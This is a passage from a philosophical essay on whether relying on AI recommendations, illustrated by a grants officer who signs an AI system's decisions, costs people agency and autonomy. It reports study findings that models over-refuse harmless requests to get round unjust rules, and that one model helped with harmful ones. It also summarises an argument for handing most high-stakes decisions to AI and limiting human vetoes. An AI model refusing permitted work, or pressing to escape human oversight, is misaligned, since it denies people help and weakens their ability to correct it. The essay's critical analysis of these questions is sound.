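These sums treat all mistakes as equally bad. The officer may be best at spotting the worst ones, since it is easier to notice that the only food bank in town is about to close than that the system has slightly overrated a choir. If each of the five errors she catches would have done three times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, she prevents as much harm as 15 ordinary mistakes would cause. That outweighs the 9 she makes, so the review is worthwhile even at one in ten, before counting her time.

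Other ways of checking may take less work. In the 2023 paper *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer suggests reviewing a sample when there are many small decisions, and a larger share when each decision matters more. The officer might do more good by studying four files properly each month than by glancing at forty. Conitzer also points out that letting people overrule a system can remove one of its advantages, since they might take bribes and a system with a fixed policy can't. He suggests allowing an override only if a large majority of human judges agree on it.

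### How good the advice is

The figure of 90 is invented, but the consequentialist reply needs something like it to be true. In one encouraging study, Dillion and colleagues (2025), whom Landes, Francis and Everett cite, found that people rated a large language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a moral expert's.

But a high rating doesn't make advice right. People who rate moral advice can only compare it with what they already think, so advice that shares their prejudices tends to please them. Slaveholders in the 1850s would probably have given high marks to an adviser who recommended obeying the Fugitive Slave Act. The length and style of an answer also often sway the people who judge it, which is why the philosopher Seth Lazar, who runs a laboratory that tests the moral reasoning of AI models, gives such ratings little weight.

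In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Lazar reported that his group, using other methods, had found the models better than people, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features of a written case. In an early test with twelve cases, irrelevant detail lowered the models' scores relative to people's. In a later test with a thousand cases, it made little difference to what the best models noticed.

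Lazar also re-examined the results of a project called MoReBench, in which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for marking answers to moral dilemmas. The best models met only 60 to 70% of the criteria, but nobody had measured how well people would do. So Lazar and Menghang Zhu gave the models the same instructions as the philosophers and asked them to write criteria too. Scored in the same way, the models reached as much as 89%, and their criteria were less ambiguous than the experts'. Lazar concludes that models can already reason well about a single written case, or that developers can get them to.

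The models were less good at making coherent judgements. Lazar and two colleagues wrote sets of seven statements, each describing a clearly better outcome than the last. A set might describe a charity saving one library, then two, and so on up to seven. They had the models choose repeatedly between each statement and an unrelated alternative. As the number of libraries rises, a coherent chooser should pick them at least as often. The best models scored between 70 and 80% on this test, and they were less coherent about subjects far from their training. An officer should worry about a system that prefers the youth club to the theatre when thirty teenagers use the club, but prefers the theatre when fifty do.

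How far these results support following the system depends partly on what the officer needs from it. Lazar distinguishes knowing which act the reasons support from being disposed to do it, and his group has mostly tested for the knowledge. An adviser needs little more than that. Lazar also remarks that whoever summarises a real situation in a few hundred words has already done most of the work of noticing what matters. Grant applications are written documents, so a system can work on them much as it works on test cases. But the applicants write them, and the youth club's application may seem strong only because its treasurer writes well.

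None of these tests gives a score like 90 right answers out of 100. Lazar doesn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. He asks whether an answer is well reasoned and within a range society can accept, so two opposite recommendations could both pass. He thinks current models probably reason about morality better than the median person, which makes the consequentialist's premise much easier to believe than it was in 2021. But to justify following a particular grants system, the foundation would have to find out what its grants achieved and what happened to the people it refused.

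### When everyone follows the same system

A system can also be right more often than any officer and still treat some people worse than several officers deciding independently would, because it repeats its mistakes on the same applicants. Suppose a deserving lunch club applies to three foundations and needs only one of them to say yes. If three officers decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that all three refuse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three foundations use the same system, which is right 90% of the time and gives the same answer each time, the chance is 10%.

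Officers can share prejudices too, so their decisions are never fully independent. The chance that three different systems would all wrongly refuse is one in a thousand only if their errors are independent, and systems from different companies can share faults. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali tested whether models would help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, in cases where helping would harm nobody. All the models deferred too much to rules, to some degree. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of rule. Grok helped with most of the harmless requests but also with many that were obviously harmful. Lazar blames how companies train the models after they have learned language, not an inability to do better.

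A similar fault could do damage in a grants system, even though the system isn't helping anyone evade a rule. Suppose that every foundation requires the treasurer's signature and the lunch club's treasurer died last week. A sensible officer would accept the chairman's signature instead. If every foundation's system enforces the rule, the club will be refused everywhere, and nobody will have a different decision to compare with the refusals. Hiding a few recommendations a month until the officer has entered her own would help here too, so even a consequentialist who cares nothing for her authorship has a reason to want her to think for herself.

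## The consequentialist reply that agency is one of the goods to be weighed

A consequentialist can accept that the grants officer loses something by signing every recommendation, count that loss as a bad result, and weigh it against what happens to the lunch club and the food bank.

The utilitarian John Stuart Mill offers some of the best support for counting agency as a good. In *On Liberty* (1859), he imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He thought that replacing even the people of his own day with these machines would be a considerable loss, though he considered those people "starved specimens" of what human beings could become. He wrote that it matters both what people do and "what manner of men they are that do it".

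Mill was attacking blind obedience to custom. He thought people exercise their judgement, and even their moral preferences, only when they make a choice, and that someone who follows a custom because it is the custom makes none. A man who plans his own life needs observation, reasoning, and the self-control to stick to his decisions, but he needs only an ape's ability to imitate if he lets the world plan it for him. Mill admitted that the imitator might still live a good life and stay out of trouble.

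He gave three reasons for not following a custom just because it exists. The custom may rest on experience that is too narrow or that people have misread. It may suit most people but not the person following it. And even if it is sound and suits that person, following it blindly develops none of their distinctively human powers. An AI system with plenty of data and a full file on every applicant could overcome the worries about narrow experience and poor fit, but however accurate it became, the officer's own powers would still go unused.

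The automatons give the robot objection less support than they seem to. If machines replaced everyone, the world would also lose people's happiness and friendships, so a person could regret the exchange without caring who makes the decisions. Nozick's result machine is a cleaner test because the person still exists. Mill was also defending freedom in matters that don't primarily concern other people. He might have wanted the officer to choose her own religion and friends, but still expected her to follow the system at work if it treated the applicants better.

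### What kind of good agency is

Mill complained that most people saw no "intrinsic worth" in individuality. He called it one of the "principal ingredients of human happiness". He also argued that it benefits everyone else, because a few original people introduce better ways of living that others can copy. A consequentialist would treat the officer differently depending on which of these claims she accepted about agency.

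If agency is valuable only for its results, the officer should use her own judgement when it leads to better grants or preserves her ability to make them. On this view, she has no reason to regret following the system when it does better.

If agency is part of well-being, her life goes worse when she never judges anything at work, even if she is content. But other goods could make up for this loss. If the foundation let her go home early to be with her daughter, she might be better off overall.

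If agency is good in itself, whether or not it benefits anybody, then each decision she doesn't make leaves the world slightly worse. Her happier afternoons wouldn't restore the lost agency, though a consequentialist could still judge them worth more.

Utilitarians who count only happiness can't accept that a contented officer has lost anything. Other consequentialists can, because they can count other goods too. According to Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, consequentialism emerged in the mid-twentieth century as a generalisation of utilitarianism that made room for such goods. But consequentialists who count agency as a good then have to compare the value of an hour of somebody's judgement with that of a repaired van, and there is no agreed scale for that.

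### Whether a theory of autonomy adds anything

Some philosophers think autonomy needs a more central place than this. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue that understanding what matters morally about algorithmic systems requires understanding how those systems affect people's autonomy. On their account, autonomy depends partly on a person's relation to her own values and partly on her circumstances, such as whether other people have arbitrary power over her. They don't try to convert consequentialists, and they expect that the book probably won't persuade readers who reject the value of autonomy.

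Hill, in *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, thinks they are too modest, because consequentialists and virtue ethicists can accept most of what they say about particular cases. Two of the book's cases concern teachers and a prisoner:

- Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art. Their schools used TVAAS, a system that rates teachers by students' test scores. It had no scores for their subjects, so it rated them by their schools' overall results. When those collapsed one year, Wagner missed a bonus and Braeuner missed tenure, although every other measure showed them to be excellent teachers.
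- Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a shooting and a car theft. The court referred to his high risk scores from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, when it gave him the maximum sentence of more than ten years.

Rubel, Castro and Pham hold that an action is permissible only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. They give four reasons why people couldn't endorse these systems. The systems are unreliable (COMPAS was right in about 68% of cases), they judge people by things outside their control, the stakes are high, and COMPAS's errors fall more heavily on black defendants. Hill points out that the argument depends entirely on these four reasons. A consequentialist can use them to say that decisions made this way have bad results, and a virtue ethicist can use them to say that such decisions neither show nor encourage virtue.

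Hill also tries to refute the endorsement principle. He imagines that after a nuclear war an AI system looks after the few survivors, but will torture and kill them all if they agree on a moral principle. He argues that it would still be permissible for one survivor to hug another, although they couldn't all reasonably endorse a principle that allows it. A defender could reply that each survivor could endorse the principle as long as somebody else didn't, so the example works only if everyone has to endorse it at once.

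Instead of the endorsement principle, Hill suggests that using an algorithm is wrong if common sense and every plausible moral theory condemn it. That is convincing about Wagner and Loomis, but it doesn't settle the grants officer's case. Her system is accurate, and the four reasons concern the people an algorithm judges, not the person who signs. The theories also disagree about her, since a utilitarian who counts only happiness will approve of her signing and a Kantian won't. A consequentialist who wants to say that the officer loses something has to count agency itself as a good and explain what agency is, perhaps using the account that Rubel and colleagues give.

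### Respecting autonomy or promoting it

Kantians will object that a consequentialist who counts autonomy as one good among others has misunderstood it. In their view, autonomy calls for respect, which means not overriding people's choices, and this is a different aim from producing as much autonomy as possible. Rubel and colleagues similarly describe people as a source of value and call coercion and deception "an affront to persons as choosers and self-governors".

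Suppose the trustees of a larger foundation want to see what happens if the system makes every decision for a year. Maya, who runs the northern office alone, refuses, as her contract allows. The trustees will therefore run the trial in the southern office, where five officers would hate it but have no right to refuse. The director could spare them by secretly replacing Maya's decisions with the system's before the letters go out.

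If autonomy is something to promote, and nothing else is at stake, the director should deceive Maya, because one officer instead of five will lose a year of decisions. If autonomy demands respect, he must not deceive her, even for the sake of the others. Philosophers call such a principle a constraint. Preston-Roedder (2017) writes in *Civic Trust* that people must keep to a constraint even if breaking it is the only way to prevent more breaches of the same kind. One of his examples is that we may not take one person's organs to save several others who need transplants.

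A consequentialist can reply that the southern officers don't want to lose their decisions either. The director would be doing something to Maya, but would only be letting the trustees do something to the other five. This distinction between doing and allowing may be important, but valuing autonomy highly doesn't explain why it matters. The consequentialist can add that directors who secretly change people's decisions usually do a lot of harm, so a firm rule against it probably has the best results. Kantians will find this too weak, because it makes Maya's protection depend on a forecast of the rule's results.

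However this dispute turns out, it lends little support to the robot objection, because nobody overrides the grants officer. She gives up her decisions herself. A constraint on how people treat each other protects Maya, but it doesn't require the officer to read her files. A Kantian who wants to require that needs a duty to oneself, such as Wolff's obligation to remain autonomous.

Promoting agency might even be a reason for the officer to sign. The applicants have agency too, and a good grant can give thirty teenagers a club to run or a disabled man a way to travel where he likes. If the system finds more of these grants than she would, a consequentialist who cares about agency may want her to follow its decisions.

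### How much deciding for oneself has to be worth

If the system decides 90 applications in a hundred correctly and the officer would decide 70 correctly, then deciding for herself means 20 fewer right decisions per hundred applications, or 0.2 per application. So if a right decision is worth 1, making a decision herself has to be worth more than 0.2 to justify refusing to follow the system. Using her own judgement on five applications would then have to be worth more than a lunch club getting a grant it should have had, which is hard to believe for most of the applications she handles.

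But 0.2 is an average. She may know theatres well enough to get 85% of their applications right, which would reduce the loss on those to 0.05. If two grants are on a par, in Chang's sense, nothing is lost by letting her choose between them.

The benefit to her probably varies as well. Suppose the first four decisions she makes each month are worth 0.5 each, because they keep her curious about the applicants, while the other thirty-six are worth only 0.05 each. She should then decide four applications and sign the rest. She would gain 2 from those four, and the applicants would lose 0.8. A consequentialist who counts agency can therefore recommend that she read only some of the files.

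It is less clear which four she should choose. If a mistake about the only food bank in town would be ten times as bad as an ordinary one, the expected loss from deciding that application herself is 2 instead of 0.2. This suggests that she should decide about choirs and leave the food bank to the system, although most people who want human oversight want it for the most important decisions. They could answer that important decisions are also the ones most worth making for oneself, but then the value of making them has to rise as fast as the stakes do.

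### If the system gets worse

These sums assume the system stays accurate. Suppose it starts getting only 60 of every 100 applications right, perhaps because applicants have learned how to word their applications to suit it. An officer who has kept her skill reviews its recommendations and corrects half of the 40 errors, which adds 20 right decisions. She also wrongly overturns one in twenty of its 60 right answers, which removes 3. The total is 60 + 20 − 3 = 77 right decisions.

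An officer whose skill has faded might catch only a tenth of the errors. She adds 4 right decisions, loses the same 3, and ends up with 61, compared with the 60 she would have got by signing everything.

Keeping her skill yields 16 more right decisions per hundred when the system is this bad, but the same review adds only half a right decision per hundred when the system is 90% accurate.

Her skill therefore protects applicants if the system fails. Suppose she can maintain her skill by deciding one application in ten herself. While the system works, applicants lose 2 right decisions in every hundred, because she gets seven of her ten right where the system would get nine. When the system fails and she reviews everything, they gain 16 in every hundred. On these figures, the practice produces more right decisions overall if the system is failing for more than a ninth of the time.

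That assumes she notices the failure. If her errors and the system's are independent, she will disagree with it on 34% of applications while it works and on 46% after it gets worse. She would need to decide about a hundred applications herself to be fairly sure something had changed, and at four a month that would take two years. The foundation would find out much sooner by checking what its grants achieved.

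If people's judgement fades like this, somebody needs to keep the skill, but not every officer has to. A foundation with six officers could train one of them to review the system's work and let the others sign. Under the insurance argument, those five would have no reason to think for themselves.

### From agents to recipients

Danaher distinguishes in a similar way between the value of a task's results and the value of doing it. His framework for personal AI assistants asks people to consider three risks:

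- *Losing an ability.* Danaher's bank sorts his spending automatically. He no longer keeps track of it in his head, but he saves more. He thinks this sort of loss is acceptable if the results are what matters and the assistant is unlikely to become unavailable. If the task is worth doing for its own sake, or the assistant might fail, people should keep up their own ability.
- *Losing autonomy.* An assistant can weaken the link between what people choose and what happens. For instance, someone who owns a robot vacuum cleaner can't take much credit for clean floors. Companies can also use assistants to steer people's choices. But Danaher notes that religions and states have always done this, and that an assistant can help someone who faces too many options.
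- *Losing attention to other people.* A text to say that one has arrived safely does its job even if an app sends it. A message of love may be valuable mainly because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment.

By these standards the officer could leave most grants to the system, because they matter chiefly for their results, but not the letter she writes when a club's founder dies. Danaher also points out that people do many things automatically without a machine, such as saying "I love you" back without thinking. An officer who has refused every request for a minibus for ten years out of habit may be exercising no more agency than one who signs off on the system's decisions.

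In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher worries about what happens when people hand over many kinds of decision at once. A moral patient can benefit or suffer, and others owe it duties, but it doesn't set and pursue moral goals of its own. Humans are both agents and patients, and he thinks AI could make them behave less like agents and more like patients. He compares this with the film *Wall-E*, in which robots sincerely care for people who do nothing but ride around a spaceship in motorised chairs. His example from government is an official who refuses someone welfare because an algorithm flagged the claim as possible fraud. The official is little more than a "rubber stamp" if he doesn't understand the recommendation and isn't able or inclined to question it.

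Danaher accepts that people who lose agency in one area can often find it in another, and that losing a miserable job may help them. But he fears that the alternatives will disappear at the same time. The officer might lose interest in her job and go into local politics, where algorithms also make the decisions, and she might ask an app whom she should date.

If Danaher is right, each decision people still make becomes more valuable as fewer remain. The officer's judgement at work may be worth much less than 0.2 per application if she also runs a household and a choir, and much more if she decides nothing else. A foundation that compared only its own system with its own officers would miss this. But Danaher is extrapolating from trends, and he hopes his warning will help prevent what he predicts.

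### Handing over the biggest decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous utilitarian Bentham's Bulldog (2026) welcomes much of what Danaher fears. The author argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people. The author also argues that these systems should be willing to change their values in response to moral arguments, because every past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours has probably made some too.

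The proposal sets strict conditions for handing over most important decisions. People should first have strong evidence that the systems aren't pursuing hidden aims. The systems should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and be unwilling to make their current values permanent. They should also have already done less important work well, such as running a company.

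Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies to the worry that this would disenfranchise people. Most future minds may be digital, and a world run by people might deny them any say. People could keep control of the solar system and leave distant space to the AI systems. The value of voting may lie only in the decisions it produces, since few people object that children can't vote. And even if losing political power is bad for people, better decisions might benefit billions of digital minds for every human who loses it.

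The last reply shows the drawback of treating agency as one good among many. A large enough benefit to others will outweigh the officer's judgement, however valuable that judgement is, and here the benefit is supposed to be astronomical. But its size depends on whether digital minds can be conscious, how many there will be, and whether AI systems would treat them better than people would.

Commenters on the post raised other difficulties. One argued that whoever controls the AI systems could create huge numbers of them to vote as their owner wished. Bentham's Bulldog answered that systems under such control wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't meet the conditions. The reader replied that somebody could still seize control of them after the handover. Another reader posted a chatbot's critique, which included the objection that people have an interest in autonomy and dignity apart from the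 quality of decisions.

A third reader distinguished political power from control over one's own life. Most people already have very little political power, and they might live more freely under a benevolent AI government. If that is right, a consequentialist who values agency could accept the handover as long as people kept making their own choices at home and at work. Someone else quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on the marsh pheasant, which has to walk ten steps for each peck of food but would still rather not live in a cage, even if its keeper treated it like a king.

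Bentham's Bulldog also opposes letting people veto the systems' decisions, and compares this to giving a chess novice a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves. The comparison is fair if people reject good decisions more often than they catch bad ones. But the post also recommends a legal process through which people could reverse an early handover. They could use that process well only if some of them could still recognise a bad decision.

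## The reply that delegating can itself be an exercise of autonomy

Suppose that in her first week the grants officer tested the system before relying on it. She decided a hundred old applications herself, then checked her answers and the system's against the trustees' later reviews. The system did much better than she did, so she decided to follow its recommendations on every grant under £10,000. When the youth club asked for £8,000, she approved the money without studying the application.

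The officer judged whether to rely on the system for cases like the youth club's, though she never judged that case itself. Her defenders can argue that this makes the grant decision hers. Parents who visit four schools before choosing one have a part in their daughter's education, even though they don't pick the books she will read there. This reply rejects step 1 of the robot objection, the claim that a person acts as an agent in a choice only if she judges the reasons for it. If judging the policy of relying on the system is enough, following it doesn't make the officer a mere executor.

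### Following a better guide

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. An authority is legitimate if a person conforms better to the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by following her own judgement. The directives should rest on those same reasons, and they replace her judgement on the matter instead of giving her one more thing to consider.

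A father whose child has a fever already has a reason to give her the right dose of medicine, and the leaflet's table of doses by weight is a better guide than his guess. If he treats the table as one opinion among several and adds a spoonful because she looks very ill, he loses the benefit of having it. Neither a leaflet nor a grants system is an authority in Raz's full sense, but the same reasoning applies.

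Raz adds a second condition, that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. Choosing the father's dose meets this condition, but deciding whether to have another child probably doesn't, even if a wise aunt would choose better.

*The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets Raz's account against Wolff's claim that authority and moral autonomy are incompatible. A defender of Raz can reply that the point of judgement is to act on good reasons, and that a person who uses her judgement to find a better guide is still using it.

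The officer's system meets the first condition if it gets more applications right than she would. It seems to meet the second as well, since the applicants have to live with her mistakes. But a defender of the robot objection can accept Raz's account and still put moral decisions in the same class as having children. The two sides then disagree about whether moral decisions belong in that class, and Raz's account doesn't settle that.

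Raz's account also doesn't require the officer to have chosen anything. An officer who began signing without ever deciding to follow the system could be as justified as one who ran the test, provided the system really is better. Philosophers dispute whether the account also requires her to have a reliable belief that it is better. So the account can show that following the system is reasonable, but it can't by itself show that the resulting grants express her own will.

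### Binding oneself

Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy supplies some of what is missing. He treats autonomy as a feature of a person rather than of her separate acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). An autonomous person can reflect on the desires and values that move her, and nobody has manipulated her reflection. On this view, the officer's autonomy depends mostly on whether she can stand back from her habit of signing and ask if it is how she wants to work, and little on whether she thought about the youth club.

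Dworkin at first required people to identify with their motives. But people can disapprove of traits that are truly their own, such as a short temper. Partly because of such objections, he dropped the explicit requirement and instead asked for the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain. This standard is lenient, since an officer who has never asked the question may still be able to.

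This account allows people to choose to accept limits. Odysseus was following his own plan when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. More generally, Reath (1998) notes in *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that autonomous people may decide, after critical reflection, to take on binding obligations. A nun who vows obedience, for example, may have thought harder about how to live than most people who never obey anyone.

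Relying on reflection has a well-known difficulty. If manipulation can produce someone's desires, it can also produce her opinion of those desires, and checking that opinion against a further one only repeats the problem. Suppose the officer had skipped the test and asked a chatbot whether it was sensible to trust AI recommendations. She would have endorsed her reliance on the system, but her endorsement would need as much checking as the recommendations. Philosophers usually answer by asking how the person came to hold her view. The officer's test on the hundred old applications helps her here, because the trustees' reviews gave her a check that didn't come from the system.

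### Ghost-written lives

Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, raises a harder problem for the reply. He accepts that a person can freely choose to defer, but argues that she still loses some autonomy. His main example comes from Thomas Hill Jr., who in 1973 described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. Nobody forces her, and she is proud to serve him. In Garnett's version, she treats her husband's wanting something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is.

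Garnett compares her with a woman who has always dreamt of being a soldier and enlists in wartime. At the front, she must obey orders and can't leave. She has second-order autonomy because she chose this life, but she lacks first-order autonomy in the choices she makes within it. Garnett calls such people "autonomously nonautonomous".

Garnett argues that being the author of one's life requires both. A novelist who decides to base her book on somebody else's plot keeps ultimate control of it, but she is less fully its author than if she had devised the plot herself. In his other example, a young man who longs to be an architect takes over the family farm because his father wants him to. He has more control over his life than someone who farms at gunpoint, but less than someone who farms because he likes cows.

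If this is right, the officer's test in her first week makes her the author of a policy, but it can't make each later grant fully hers. The two-level reply then refutes the claim that she is merely an executor, but not the claim that she has lost some authorship.

But Garnett also gives her a possible reply, because he distinguishes deferring to a person's will from deferring to an expert's judgement. He imagines reading an open email on his doctor's screen and learning that she recommended medicine X out of spite, although she judges Y to be best for him. If he wants to rely on her expertise, he should take Y. Patients who follow their doctors' advice normally care about the doctor's judgement rather than her wishes.

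Suppose the officer similarly learns that the system rated the food bank highest, but that the company selling it had added a setting that moves its own customers up the list, so the file finally recommends a choir. An officer who relies on the system for its judgement will fund the food bank. If she funds the choir anyway, she is carrying out the company's wishes.

Garnett doesn't claim that deferring to another's judgement is always harmless. He says there are many ways of falling short of autonomy and leaves this one to theories of testimony. His argument therefore applies most clearly to people who do what someone else wants. A defender of the robot objection needs a separate reason to think that an officer who trusts good judgement is worse off.

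### Whether governing oneself is worth anything

Mikhail Valdman went further in *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), which *Autonomy and Orthonomy* lists among criticisms of autonomy and related values. He questioned whether governing oneself is valuable for its own sake. If it isn't, the officer doesn't need to show that her delegation was autonomous. She can admit that the system governs her working day and deny step 4, the claim that being an executor is a loss. This reply would apply to the officer who drifted as well as the one who ran the test.

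Most people would hate to hand over their important choices, even to someone who would choose better. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* argues against treating this as evidence that they value autonomy for itself. It gives the example of a woman who complains that she has ruined her life. When a friend asks if she can find nothing of value in it, she replies that she can be proud of having brought about the disaster herself. Nobody would take this as a serious answer, but the paper argues that it could be if autonomy were valuable apart from what it does for our well-being.

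The story shows that authorship is little consolation for a disaster, but it doesn't show that authorship adds nothing to a success. A gardener whose roses thrive can take pride in growing them, which her neighbour can't do if a contractor grew his, even if his are equally good. Perhaps governing oneself makes a life better only when the life is going reasonably well. If so, the officer has some reason to want a hand in the good grants, but little reason to insist on making bad ones herself.

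People may also be reluctant because they doubt that anyone knows them well enough to choose for them, or because they worry that they couldn't go back to choosing for themselves.

### An adviser that starts from the user's principles

In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose an AI adviser that might meet the first of these worries. They adapt the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge whose reactions settle what is right for everybody. Like Firth's observer, their adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would take the user's own principles and values into account, so two users with different principles could get different advice about the same case.

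Giubilini and Savulescu claim that this would both respect and enhance people's moral autonomy. For example, the officer may believe that an applicant's writing style shouldn't count, but still favor a well-written letter when she is tired. If an adviser applies her principle when she would have failed to, the decision reflects her values better than the one she would have made alone.

They also expect the adviser to help people reach reflective equilibrium. A person seeks this by adjusting her general principles and her opinions about particular cases until they fit together. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

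All this is straightforward for a user with clear principles, but most people don't have them. The officer wants money to reach poor people and to pay for things that last, and she would say she cares about the two "about equally". Suppose the youth club's roof scores 4 out of 10 for reaching poor people and 9 for lasting, while a second-hand freezer for the food bank scores 9 and 4. If the system gives 45% of the weight to poverty, the roof wins by 6.75 to 6.25. At 55%, the freezer wins by the same margin. Both weightings are fair readings of "about equally", so whoever set the system's weights, rather than the officer's principles, determined the answer.

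With a chatbot, it may be hard to say whose values shape the decision. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that language models carry values that come from training and companies' design decisions, not from users' choices. It also stresses that AI advice can improve poor decisions and give people expertise they couldn't otherwise afford, so delegation has to be compared with what they would have done without it. An officer with no system might have decided the roof and freezer cases by whichever file lay on top. That would have been no more autonomous than following the system, though the system's decision is easier to mistake for her considered view.

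A person's principles can also conflict over time. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, asks whether an AI agent should serve the "strategic self" that set the quarter's priorities or the "exhausted self" that wanted an empty queue. The officer may have resolved in January to give small theatres a fair hearing, but on a Friday in March she wants the pile gone. An adviser that learns from her behaviour will infer that she values speed, while one that holds her to January's resolution may be enforcing a plan she has good reason to drop. Schrage thinks the important thing is her capacity to revise her commitments, which neither adviser exercises for her.

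The best thing an adviser could do about the roof and the freezer is tell her that her principles don't settle the matter and ask her what to do. The claim to enhance autonomy is most convincing here, because she would learn something about her values that she hadn't noticed. She would also have to make the decision herself.

### What the delegation has to be like

The officer's grants can count as hers because she decided to rely on the system only if she actually made that decision. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, similarly asks that people explicitly define and intend any delegation, and that it not happen secretly. But people can slip into delegating even when nothing is hidden. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies conversations with chatbots, treats it as a pattern of delegation when a user asks what to do,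 typically three or more times in one conversation, and gets specific actions instead of help with thinking. Someone could do that every evening for a year without ever deciding to delegate.

The choice also has to be informed, since she can't judge whether to rely on a system she knows nothing about. She should know how often it is right and roughly what it counts in an applicant's favour, but she needn't understand its mathematics, just as a patient needn't understand pharmacology. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) sets a higher standard for ideal delegation, which requires her also to be fully aware that handing over some of her thinking affects her own beliefs and possibly her values.

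The delegation has to be revocable, because reflecting on an arrangement is of little use to someone who can't change it. But it needn't be revocable at every moment. Odysseus's ropes worked only because his crew ignored his pleas to be untied, but they did untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. A delegation with no such end is much harder to defend as part of the person's own plan.

Finally, the delegation has to be true to the officer's values. Garnett describes a woman who only appears to defer. She has always wanted grand dinners and Chanel, so she marries a man who wants a wife who lives like that. She seems to obey him in everything, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would find another husband. An officer is in the same position if she picked the system because it matched her aims and would drop it if it stopped matching them.

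In her first week, the officer does well on most of these conditions. She has run her test, knows the system's record, and could go back to reading files tomorrow. Her choice is less free than it looks, because the foundation had already bought the system and few new employees begin by rejecting the equipment. A bigger problem is that she has hardly thought about how a theatre compares with a food bank, so she doesn't yet have many values of her own for the system's decisions to reflect.

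Ten years later she is still signing. The company has replaced the model underneath the system several times, so the product she tested no longer exists. The trustees also have a new strategy. She is like a man whose bank still pays a standing order to a charity he chose at twenty-five, though the charity has since taken up a different cause. He did choose the charity, and he can cancel the payments, but they are weak evidence of what he cares about now.

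By this time she may agree with nearly everything the system recommends. That would have been good evidence in her first week that the system suited her values, but after ten years it may only mean that she got her values from the system.

If the officer had repeated her test every January, deciding thirty applications before she saw the recommendations, her reliance after ten years would be better grounded than it was at the start. But in the original example she never repeated the test, so the two-level reply doesn't defend her reliance, though it would defend that of an officer who kept testing.

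### Being ruled well

Even careful delegation might leave a person unfree if it gave something else power over her. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues this about superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in almost every field. Many researchers hope to make such AI friendly, meaning that it would reliably care about human interests. Sparrow thinks even if they succeeded, we would be in the position of well-treated pets.

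He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, at his own pleasure, even if he never does. A slave whose master is kind and leaves her alone is still a slave, because she does as she likes only as long as he lets her.

Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only for our good would threaten our freedom. He holds that power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest it and, in the end, resist it, as citizens can overthrow a government. A superintelligence could defeat any resistance. Even if its goals would never lead it to harm us, it would still have the power to do so. Sparrow accepts that people would remain free if the AI's design made it impossible for it to act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could impose such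 a limit.

Sparrow's argument depends on there being a master, and a grants system may not be one. Zsolt Kapelner's argument in the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) doesn't depend on this. He imagines that a collection of algorithms takes over all political decisions. They govern better than people would, don't form a mind with wishes of its own, and don't carry out their makers' will. Nobody rules over anybody, so citizens can't complain that someone is treating them as inferiors, but Kapelner thinks they would still be unfree.

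Kapelner gives the example of a scientist who puts a chip in a man's brain and never sees him again. Whenever the man is about to make a decision about his career, the chip switches off his deliberation and picks an option at random. The chip mutes his will without replacing it with anyone else's. Citizens under excellent algorithms would also find that their wishes about how to live together made no difference, even if the results were good. Kapelner grants that people aren't unfree merely because they can't do something, such as breathe in outer space. Rule by algorithms is different because people set it up and could undo it.

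Neither argument applies much to a private person who can stop delegating at any time. Sparrow accepts that people can use AI as a tool for their own goals. If the man with the chip had instead tossed a coin to decide his career, chance would have played the same part, but he could have ignored the result. The officer can also ignore the last line of the file. She is more exposed to the company behind the system, which can change or withdraw it at will, as Victor Miller found when OpenAI cut off his chatbot during his campaign.

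The food bank's manager, as an applicant, never chose the system and can't stop using it, so the officer's careful delegation gives her no control. Telling her that the system serves her interests well isn't enough either. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's main condition, that people do better by their own reasons when they follow the authority, doesn't explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A foundation isn't a government, but on Pettit's view of power the manager would still need some way to contest a refusal.

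For private users, much depends on what "can stop" means. Kapelner's citizens could abolish their algorithms with a major effort, but he still counts them as unfree. *When Autonomy Breaks* predicts that people will have to choose between relying on AI for a better life and giving up a lot to keep their freedom. A man who has followed an app's advice about his job, savings and marriage for fifteen years can delete it as quickly as one who only lets it plan his meals, but he will suddenly have far more to work out for himself.

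## Whether people who follow AI advice still judge, and keep the ability to

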